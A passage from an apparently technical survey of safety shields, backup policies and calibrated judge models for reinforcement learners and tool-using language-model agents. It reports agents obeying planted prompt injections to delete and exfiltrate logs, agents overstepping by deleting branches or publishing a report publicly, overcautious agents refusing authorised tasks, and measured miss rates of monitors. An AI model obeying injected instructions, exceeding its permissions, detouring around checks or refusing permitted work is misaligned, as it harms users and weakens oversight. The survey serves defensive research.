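The filter made every run safe, but SARSA reached the goal less often with it, probably because the filter blocked some of the fast swings the car needs. The experiment is weaker evidence for the probability guarantee, because the car's movements contain no randomness and the authors set the margin of error as a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from a confidence level. The method also divides the state space into a grid, here 200 positions by 30 speeds, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells.

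### Handing over to a trusted policy

A learner can also avoid dead ends by making sure, before each action, that a trusted policy could still finish the episode acceptably. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), by Wendl, As and colleagues, does this with a budget for the whole episode instead of a limit on each step. The trusted policy, which may come from a simulator or old data, has to be safe but may earn little reward.

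The SOOPER algorithm tracks the total cost so far in each episode. When the learner proposes an action, SOOPER estimates the future cost of taking it and then following the trusted policy to the end. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the system is uncertain. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the budget, SOOPER allows the learner's action. Otherwise the trusted policy acts. For example, with a budget of 1.0 and a cost of 0.3 so far, SOOPER allows an action with an estimated future cost of 0.6 but not one with 0.8.

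The check must come before the action. In the two-week example, a trusted policy that takes over in the second week cannot help a patient who is already dependent, so it has to take over in the first week and prescribe the slow drug.

Whether SOOPER does so depends on how the builder defines the cost. Suppose the budget is 0.8, twice the weekly limit. The fast drug leads to a second-week cost of 0.6 for one patient in ten and 0.2 for the others. Its expected total is 0.24, which is within the budget, so SOOPER allows it. To express the per-step limit, the builder can instead count a cost of 1 whenever a step exceeds 0.4, and set the budget at 0.05. The expected number of violations is then at most 0.05, so the chance of any violation is at most 5%. The fast drug's expected count is 0.1, which exceeds this budget, so SOOPER switches to the trusted policy.

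Two details complicate this translation. SOOPER's theory requires the cost to change gradually with the state and action, so the jump from 0 to 1 has to be smoothed. SOOPER also discounts later costs. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, a dead end that one patient in ten reaches seven steps later has an expected discounted cost of only 0.048, so the fast drug fits the budget again. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work.

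To improve on the trusted policy, the learner trains inside its model of the system. Whenever an action would cause a handover, the simulated episode ends and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better on its own. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that makes the estimates less pessimistic, so fewer actions cause a handover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within budget and regret grows sublinearly. The proof assumes that the trusted policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's in any state, which may be hard to check in unvisited states.

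The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, which don't guarantee safety during training. All four methods began with the same trusted policy. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train that policy, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when it controlled a swinging pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when its trusted policy was learned only from a fixed dataset of two million transitions.

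The controller was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them. It acted 60 times a second, and delays in the steering and the position measurements made the car harder to control. In five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the trusted policy by the end and met the safety limit throughout training.

These results support the design more than the theorem. The theorem requires a confidence set that contains the true dynamics with high probability. In the experiments, the authors trained several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree, so the pessimistic cost is too low and the trusted policy takes over too late.

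## Certifying an agent's tool calls from its logs

A language-model agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are requests to other software to read a file, send an email or make a payment. Some of these calls do lasting damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards in the company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, it tried to migrate a production database.

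Tool calls differ from drug doses in ways that rule out most of the earlier methods. An agent cannot send part of an email, so a learner cannot start with a small, harmless version of the call and increase it gradually. Many calls cannot be undone, so a learner cannot safely learn by making mistakes. Companies also replace the model behind an agent every few months, and a guarantee about one model's behaviour does not cover its replacement.

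*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds a certified action set from the logs agents already produce. The result is a shield, a filter that lets the agent execute only the calls permitted in the current state. The cost of a task is 1 if the agent causes irreversible harm at any point and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of harm. The threshold on that probability is a risk budget, ε. The budget covers the whole task, but the shield enforces it with a fixed list of permitted calls for each state.

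### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

An agent's true state is its whole transcript. Almost no two transcripts are alike, so the builder can't count what usually happens after a given one. The builder therefore chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as "the agent holds write permission" or "the user has confirmed the change". Their truth values form the *abstract state*. Four facts give at most 16 abstract states, so each one comes up often in the logs.

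The builder also lists the types of call the agent can make. A type can include the arguments that matter, so "delete in the test folder" and "delete in production" are separate types. One type, HALT, hands the task to a human and ends the run. It is available in every state and serves as the safe starting action.

The certificate rests on four assumptions about these lists:

- The probabilities of the next abstract state depend only on the current abstract state and the call type, not on the rest of the transcript.
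- Harm is permanent, so a state that records harm never changes back.
- HALT always works and is always safe.
- The outcome of a call does not depend on which model issued it.

The last assumption lets one certificate cover every model. It is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever model makes the call. It is less reasonable when the agent emails a colleague for approval, because a more persuasive model may get a "yes" more often. Whether HALT is safe also depends on the task, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

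### Bounding the outcomes of each call

Baheri and Wei call each pair of an abstract state and a call type a row. For every row, the builder declares which abstract states the call could lead to, and the frequencies come from the logs. For a document-editing agent, one row might be "overwrite a file that has no backup", with two declared outcomes. Either the work survives or the agent destroys something nobody can restore. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 such calls, none of which caused a loss.

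The confidence set for a row contains every list of probabilities over the declared outcomes that lies close enough to the observed frequencies. To measure closeness, one adds up the absolute differences, and the total may not exceed the radius

√((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

Here n is the number of observations of the row, k the number of declared outcomes, R the number of rows and δ the accepted probability of failure. With k = 2, R = 20, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 6.68 and the radius is 0.058. Probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice, as a decrease in one and an increase in the other, so at most 0.029 can move to the harmful outcome. The certificate must therefore allow for a 2.9% chance of loss on the next call even if all 4,000 observed calls were harmless.

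The radius depends only weakly on the size of the lists. Increasing the number of declared outcomes from two to ten raises it from 0.058 to 0.080, and having a hundred times as many rows raises it to 0.075. The amount of data matters more, because every row needs its own 4,000 observations.

The formula assumes a fixed sample size, but the number of times an agent uses a tool can depend on the outcomes. For example, it may give up on a tool after the first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each row before anyone looks at the logs. They use the first n outcomes and discard the rest, so whether an outcome counts never depends on the outcome itself. A row with fewer than n observations gets the widest possible set, which contains every probability distribution over its declared outcomes. If n is 4,000, a row with 3,999 harmless observations is treated the same as a row the agent never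 tried. For logs that someone has already examined, they recommend held-out data or an interval that is valid at every sample size at once, like the confidence ellipsoid for linear costs.

### Finding the worst case and forbidding calls

The next calculation resembles the backward recursion for dead ends, but it assumes the worst about the agent as well as about the probabilities.

1. Give every state that records harm a risk of 1, and the state after HALT a risk of 0. All others start at 0.
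2. For each permitted call in each remaining state, start from the observed frequencies and move as much probability as the radius allows from the least risky outcomes to the most risky. Then average the risks of the outcomes.
3. Give each state the risk of its worst permitted call.
4. Repeat the second and third steps once for each call the task may contain.

The value at the starting state is the certified risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, it bounds the true risk for every agent that executes only permitted calls, including agents that remember the whole transcript, choose at random or try to do harm.

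If a task allows ten calls and the worst agent overwrites a file with each of them, a risk of 2.9% per call becomes about 25% for the task. Keeping the total under a 5% budget requires a risk of about 0.5% per call, which takes roughly 128,000 harmless observations of this one row to certify. For rows with two outcomes, a builder can instead use a binomial bound, as Hashimoto and colleagues do, and would need only about 1,170 observations.

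Adding a fact to the abstract state often takes less work than collecting more data. If the state records whether the agent has already overwritten a file, the shield can permit the call once, at a risk of 2.9%, and forbid it afterwards, since two calls would bring the risk to 5.7%. If the state records that a backup exists, the call carries no risk in that state, because overwriting no longer leads to an irreversible loss.

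The algorithm builds the shield by first permitting every call, then forbidding one call in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the allowed limit. For each possible removal, it divides the reduction in risk by the sum of a small constant and how often a reference agent pursuing the task makes that call, then picks the removal with the highest ratio. It therefore first removes calls that the task never needs. It also prefers removals that keep the goal reachable. The algorithm always finishes, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, but it may not find the least restrictive shield.

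The same logs can be used to choose the shield and certify it, because the confidence sets are for the outcome probabilities, which do not depend on the shield. If every set contains the true probabilities, the certificate is valid for all possible shields at once. The Mountain Car method needed a fresh dataset for certification because it had used the old one to select its safe set.

### A grid where the true risk is known

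Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, where they could calculate the true risk exactly. The central 3 × 3 block was unsafe, and the agent had to travel between opposite corners in at most 16 moves. Each move had a 0.16 probability of slipping. Without a shield, the worst possible agent reached the unsafe block almost every time.

From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the algorithm built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The true worst-case risk was 0.009, one eighth of the certified value. An adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, while a competent agent and a random one never did. The shield forbade the moves that led into the block but left the agent a route from its starting corner to the goal.

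The gap between 0.072 and 0.009 comes mostly from the width of the confidence sets. Each of the 200 rows had a fixed sample of 672 observations. If a move has three possible outcomes, the radius of its confidence set is about 0.17, so the worst case can add almost nine percentage points of risk to any move beside the block. When Baheri and Wei recalculated the certificate for the same shield with more logs, it fell from 0.189 at 3,000 episodes to 0.023 at 120,000. The excess over the true risk shrank about thirteenfold with forty times the data, faster than the square-root rate their theorem guarantees.

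Discarding surplus observations also makes the shield stricter. It forbade 50.5% of the available state-call pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

### Five shields for a file system

The second test was closer to an agent's real work. In a simulated file system, the agent had to change a file in a protected production folder after getting confirmation. It had tools to read, change permissions, write, delete and send, plus HALT. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in the protected folder, had write permission, had confirmation and had issued a destructive call. The agent could cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out.

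The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never took either route, so they contained no example of harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from them, with a risk budget of 0.05. A shield could forbid any of 96 state-call pairs. They then ran an adversary against each shield, and the table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

| Shield | How it treats the logs | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Share of pairs forbidden |
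|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Takes the observed frequencies as exact | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Policy-specific | Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0 (that agent only) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Count threshold | Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | Combines the counts with a prior distribution | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | Assumes the worst within the confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

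The first two shields certified zero risk and failed every time, because they treated any harm missing from the logs as impossible. The competent agent finished 99% of its tasks with each of the five shields, so its success rate can't be used to tell which shield is better. A difference would appear with an agent that works differently and needs some of the 77 or so pairs that the count threshold forbids.

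Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about four pairs, although the logs contained no accident. The scripted agent had never made the dangerous calls, so their rows got the widest confidence set, in which any declared outcome could have probability 1. Some declared outcomes were states from which harm could follow, so the algorithm calculated a high risk for these calls and removed them.

A certified risk of exactly zero therefore depends on the declared lists of outcomes, not on the frequencies in the logs. If a permitted call had a harmful outcome on its list, its certified risk would still be 0.029 after 4,000 harmless observations. The certified risk can be zero only if no sequence of permitted calls leads to harm through the declared outcomes. A builder could get the same zero without logs by applying the strict backward rule of Xiong and colleagues, which uses only the lists of possible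 next states.

If a list leaves out an outcome that can happen, the certificate has no value for that call. Suppose the builder declares that "write in the test folder" can only change test files, but one of those files is a link to a production file. The shield will permit the call with a certified risk of zero, and more logs will not help unless the agent uses the link. Declaring extra outcomes is safe because it only loosens the certificate. Outcome frequencies matter for calls that the task needs even though they can sometimes cause harm, like the moves on the grid.

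### Language models behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then tested the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs on seven controllers, without refitting it. The controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two temperatures, which set how random a model's choices are. The models read the full transcript but not the abstract state. In about a quarter of the episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

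When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and the model had to choose again. After four blocked calls in a row, the run ended with HALT. Each controller ran 150 episodes without the shield and 150 with it. The paper gives detailed results for five of the controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Blocks per 100 executed calls |
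|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in the 1,050 episodes with the shield. At 95% confidence, each controller's true harm rate is below 2%, and the average is below 0.29%. The experiment mainly checks that the shield works as designed, since a zero certificate already implies zero harm if the declared lists are complete. It could not reveal other kinds of harm, because the sandbox defines only the two routes.

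The 7B model at temperature 0 was unsafe only when the hidden instruction was present, which it followed in 31 of 39 episodes. The shield blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else, so the model's success rate stayed the same. The 3B model usually tried to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model often went back and got the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 always began by attempting a forbidden permission change, never finished a task and always halted safely.

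A shield can't make an agent more capable or make an overcautious agent use the calls the shield permits. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 configurations of models and agent software on authorised tasks that look risky and forbidden tasks that look routine. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones.

### Why the permissions do not grow by themselves

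This method learns outcome probabilities from logs. Unlike the learner in the dosing problem, the agent behind the shield cannot explore to enlarge its own permissions, and it has no role in the calculation.

A forbidden call also produces no new logs while the shield is running, and, as with unrelated actions, data on permitted calls provide no information about its outcomes. More data can lower the risk assigned to the permitted calls, which can free part of the budget for a forbidden call that already has enough observations. A call with too few observations and a harmful outcome on its list stays at the worst case however long the agent runs.

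To permit such a call, people have to collect its outcomes some other way, for example in a test copy of the system or through calls that a human approves one by one, and then recalculate the shield. Data from a test copy help only if the copy behaves like the real system. Each recalculation with new data adds another chance that a confidence set misses the truth, so a builder who plans ten recalculations should divide δ by ten.

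### After a block

The certificate limits only which calls the agent executes, so the builder can choose what happens after a call is blocked. The simplest choice is to halt, which is safe if HALT is safe but abandons the task. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on task completion and safety with a household agent in a simulator. Its monitor used a table of transition probabilities learned from 30 runs per task and intervened whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%. Without intervention, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6% but also cut task completion to 10.4%. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe behaviour was 14.1% and task completion was 47.7%.

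More runs were unsafe with the warning because the agent could ignore it. Baheri and Wei's shield keeps the call blocked while the agent reconsiders, so asking it to reconsider does not reduce safety. Baheri and Wei's table describes how the environment responds to a call. Wang and colleagues' table describes how one agent behaves in its environment, so it needs new runs whenever the model changes. Thirty runs are too few for a guarantee. By Wang and colleagues' analysis, certifying the household tables would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

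Each denial that Anthropic's coding agent receives comes with an instruction to look for a safer way. Because an agent that can retry may get stuck, it stops and asks a human after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If no human is available, the process ends. Mistaken blocks are tolerable under this limit because most of them lead to one retry instead of ending the session.

Telling the agent why the system blocked a call helps somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared denials with and without feedback across five models. Feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly, for example after obtaining a missing confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

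A more direct response is to name a call the agent may make. In one task in *MENTOR* (2026), the rules required an economy flight, but the agent tried to book business class. A rule-based shield blocked this in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. MENTOR instead proposes an exact permitted call, either a corrected version of the blocked one or a step that must come before it.

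*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prepares an alternative to blocked calls before the task begins. Language models help turn a company's written policy into formal rules about sequences of calls, and people check the result. For each request, the agent writes a plan with branches, and an automatic verifier checks that every path obeys the rules. For example, a plan to cancel a customer's flight fails if it looks up the booking and cancels it when it is less than 24 hours old, without checking whether the customer has already flown. The verifier reports the problem and the planner tries again, up to eight times. While the agent works, a monitor checks every call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan.

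The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. "Clean success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Benchmark | Clean success, no guardrail | Best other guardrail | Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail service | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
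| Files and terminal | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria had no rule violations with any of the four models tested. But its monitor blocks anything that would break the formal rules, and the same rules define a violation, so this result is little evidence that the rules match the policy. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Their experiments also don't isolate how much the plan helps after a block, because they never ran the monitor without a plan, and the other guardrails, which had no plan, also used different checks.

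A plan can enforce a rule that requires a follow-up call, but a shield can't. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that no filter acting before each call can guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation without also stopping legitimate payments. Blocking calls after a payment does not produce the confirmation. Soteria checks such rules in advance by requiring the follow-up call on every path that completes the plan, and it checks again at the end that no required call is outstanding.

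When stopping is dangerous, the filter needs another action to substitute for the agent's. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a small language model in a simulator to choose that action. They define a margin that measures the distance to failure, such as the money left in a shopping budget or the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. The model learns to predict the smallest margin that will occur after an action if the model does its best to avoid failure from then on. If the prediction for the agent's proposed action is negative, the model's action replaces the agent's.

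In simulated driving, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it drove alone, compared with 85% for a controller that knew the exact state of the world. The model was also tested as a filter on other models and compared with a guard that could only stop the car. The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, but it did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal. Adding a good recovery policy to that guard barely helped, because the guard looked only one step ahead and often intervened when a crash was already unavoidable.

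The trained filter has no certificate. It overestimated its ability to recover and flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. Training also requires a simulator with realistic outcomes. In a shopping test, the filter kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

A call that replaces a blocked or failed one has to pass the same check as the original. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may use another scanner, or it may upload the file unscanned and still appear to have finished the task. Baheri and Wei's shield prevents the unscanned upload only if the abstract state records whether the file has passed a scan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a real case in which an agent failed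 to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The company's automatic check blocked the attempt.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so logs from an agent without a filter do not show how it will behave with one. Ray ran the same 389 tasks, each containing a planted attack, with and without a filter that used a small language model as judge. The filter stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the filter. With a larger judge that blocked fewer calls, the filter stopped 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's certificate covers every sequence of permitted calls, so it still holds when blocking changes the agent's behavior. It does not predict task success, so a builder has to run the agent behind the shield to find out how many tasks the agent still completes.

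## Calibrating a fallible judge of tool calls

Baheri and Wei's shield depends on facts that ordinary software can determine, such as whether the agent has write permission. Software can't check every rule this way. Whether an email reveals personal data, for example, depends on its meaning, since a customer's name may be harmless in a greeting but not beside a diagnosis. For such rules, a builder can use a *judge*, a model that scores how likely a proposed tool call is to break the rule. Any judge makes two kinds of mistake, measured by its *miss rate*, the share of violating calls it lets through, and its *false-block rate*, the share of acceptable calls it blocks.

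### From scores to permitted calls

The simplest filter permits every call that scores below a threshold and blocks the rest, so the permitted calls take the place of the certified action set. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using calls already known to be violations. Ray gives the procedure for a target miss rate δ:

1. Score n violating calls with the judge.
2. Multiply n + 1 by δ and round down to a whole number k.
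3. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block every call.

This argument assumes exchangeability, which holds if the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, so that its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The next violation gets through only if its score takes one of the k lowest places, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), at most δ.

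With k = 1, the threshold is the lowest score among the examples. The filter would have missed none of them, and its certified miss rate is 1/(n + 1). This is above zero because the next violation may score lower than every earlier one. The certified rate is 9.1% with ten examples and 5% with 19. A builder with a 5% target and only 18 examples has to block everything, even if the judge is perfect.

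The guarantee holds even for a useless judge. If the scores were random, a 5% target miss rate would make the filter block about 95% of all calls, acceptable or not. A better judge lets more acceptable calls through at the same target.

This certificate is weaker than the dose certificates in two ways. First, a confidence ellipsoid gives a 95% chance that no certified dose exceeds the limit in the whole run, whereas a calibrated judge is expected to let through up to one violation in 20, so the risk grows with each violation the agent attempts. Second, the 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the builder might have collected. With 19 examples, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 38% of those sets and above 10% for about 14%. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold misses at most 5% of violations, the builder needs 59 examples with no misses.

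Violations are usually rare, so the builder has to label many calls to find enough of them. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), five graders labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs of agents that test systems for security weaknesses. Only 7.7% of the calls went beyond what the agents had permission to do, even though the tasks were designed to encourage this. The last column of the table assumes this rate.

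| Target miss rate | Violations needed, on average | Violations needed, 95% confidence | Calls to label for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | about 380 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 770 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 3,900 |

### Misses against false blocks

Suppose a judge's scores fall into four bands.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
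| 0.75 to 1 | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the filter misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of acceptable calls. At 0.50 both rates are 15%, and at 0.25 they are 5% and 40%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the judge's trade-off curve, usually called the ROC curve.

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule using only these scores can do better than the curve, however it processes them. Blocking the bands in descending order of the ratio in the last column catches a given share of violations with the fewest false blocks. Any other rule that catches as many must replace some calls from a high-ratio band with calls from a lower one, and so block more acceptable calls. If a judge's scores don't rise with the ratio, the best rule first reorders them by the ratio.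 To reach a point between two thresholds, the filter can block part of a band at random. For example, blocking half of the third band gives 10% misses and 27.5% false blocks.

To improve on the curve, the judge needs more information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. Given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion model managed 56% and a half-billion model 50%, so the judge must also be capable enough to use the information.

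The trade-off also appears in a deployed system, the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, where model-based classifiers approve or block each tool call. According to gu-log (2026), a summary of the company's account, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real violations. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4%, which spares users about 800 interruptions per 10,000 calls, but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 violations in the sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 28%.

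### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

Ray measured the burden of calibration in practice using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Twenty-three judges each scored the same 132 instructions. The 97 from users counted as acceptable, and the 35 from attackers counted as violations.

Ray first compared the judges by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which here plots violations caught against false blocks. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The judge in the four-band example has about 0.90. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, and 35 violations were too few to rank most of the judges. To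 detect an AUC difference of 0.05, Ray would have needed about 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the pair of judges.

Calibration then split the items randomly into two halves 500 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the errors. A 5% target requires 19 violations in the half that sets the threshold, but half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18, so all 23 judges blocked everything. With so few violations, even a perfect judge would have done the same.

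At a 10% target, half the data is enough for k = 1. With that setting, the judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of acceptable items. The formula gives a miss rate of about 5%, and ties probably explain the difference. If several violations share the lowest score, a threshold at that score blocks all of them, along with every acceptable item that scores the same or higher. Using all 35 violations would have allowed a 5% target, but the threshold would have been the same or lower, so the filter would have blocked at least as many acceptable items.

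The 78% is not typical of all judges or violations. The items were instructions without the context that would show who gave them, and some of the attackers' instructions look harmless on their own. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, also with a 10% target, results depended heavily on the judge. The judges in the next table are Qwen2.5 models.

| Judge's size in parameters | AUC | Violations missed | Acceptable calls blocked |
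|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge blocked more than half of the acceptable calls despite an AUC of 0.92. AUC averages over the whole curve, while a low target miss rate uses only one end of it. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted attacks, three judges had the same AUC of 0.92, but at a 10% target miss rate one blocked 25% of acceptable instructions and the other two blocked 54% and 56%. These percentages are rough because the test had only 17 acceptable instructions. Ray therefore recommends stating the requirement as a point on the curve, such as at most 10% false blocks at a 5% miss rate, rather than as an AUC.

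A model marketed as a safety filter needs the same test. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the AgentDojo attacks and blocked 10% of the acceptable items. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, but a request to send money to an attacker's account contains no harmful language.

### Judges with few scores, or none

Ties are common because language models tend to answer with round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude returned only 11 different values and GPT-4o returned 10. A threshold can separate the emails only at those values, so moving it from one value to the next can change the error rates a lot.

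The study calibrated the false-block rate instead of the miss rate, using 2,000 legitimate emails and a target of 1%. With Claude's scores, a threshold chosen in the usual way on validation data flagged 4% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but it caught 87.5% of malicious emails, down from 93.8%. With GPT-4o's scores, the conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of malicious ones. A second test added some randomness to GPT-4o's answers. With one answer per email, the scores took 33 different values and the conformal threshold caught 28.5% of malicious emails. Averaging three answers gave 105 values and raised the share caught to 73.2%, while the false-block rate stayed at about 0.5%.

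Legitimate examples are much easier to collect than violations, so this version suits a company that has only a few people to review flagged messages. It does not limit missed violations, so it is the wrong guarantee when one could do lasting damage.

Some judges return only "block" or "allow", so there is no threshold to set. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) chooses between prompts instead. An optimiser writes 20 candidate prompts using training data. On separate data, the method counts how many attacks each prompt misses and calculates an upper limit on its true miss rate. It discards prompts whose limit is above the target, then picks the one that blocks the fewest acceptable inputs.

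Trying many prompts increases the chance that a bad one looks good by luck, so the method divides the permitted failure probability among them. With a 10% failure probability and a 10% target miss rate, a single prompt must catch 22 attacks without a miss to be certified. With 20 candidates, each must catch 51. The method certified no prompt in four of 12 test settings.

A second version, CRISP, certified one in all 12 by writing new prompts in response to the failures of earlier ones. Because repeated testing on the same data would let the prompts adapt to it, CRISP reveals only limited information about each result on the certification data. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a basic prompt missed 38% of attacks hidden in documents and web pages, and let through 93% of acceptable inputs. CRISP's prompts gave the following results on new data.

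| Target miss rate | Attacks missed | Acceptable inputs let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

### A threshold for each kind of argument

A single threshold for whole calls can hide the errors that matter most. For example, an email call has a recipient, a subject, a body and perhaps attachments. Text from a web page may legitimately appear in the body, but it should not determine the recipient. If the filter makes all its mistakes on recipients, its average error rate over all arguments can still be low.

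Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. If one kind of argument makes up a share p of all arguments, limiting the average violation rate to α allows a rate of up to α/p for that kind. In their data, about 12% of arguments named a target, such as a recipient or an account, so an average limit of 1% would permit about 8% of targets to be wrong. To keep wrong targets within 1% through the average limit alone, the builder would have to lower it to 0.12% and block far more of everything else.

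Their solution gives each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and calibrates a threshold for each role. An argument counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. Its score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. For a role with n examples, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

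(violations permitted + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit for the role

If an argument scores above its role's threshold, the filter restores a trusted value where there is one and otherwise refuses to proceed.

By the same calculation, each role needs enough examples of its own. Each model's runs supplied between 145 and 531 targets, enough to support a 1% limit. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were much rarer, with at most 22 examples per model, so Rahman and colleagues calibrated them together with targets and commands. The combined group met a 1% limit, but by the same α/p calculation, credentials could exceed 1% within it. The tests found no credential violations. However, certifying a 1% limit for credentials alone with 95% confidence would take about 300 examples, and all six models together produced 91.

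On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 10.5% of all target arguments were violated and still permitted under a 10% limit on the average, compared with none under calibration by role. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the same limit permitted every attacked target. Calibration by role again permitted none.

Protection by role had a substantial downside. The next table gives averages over six models on AgentDojo. In each case, the filter restored trusted values where it could.

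| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Acceptable arguments changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One calibrated limit on the average | 6.0% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
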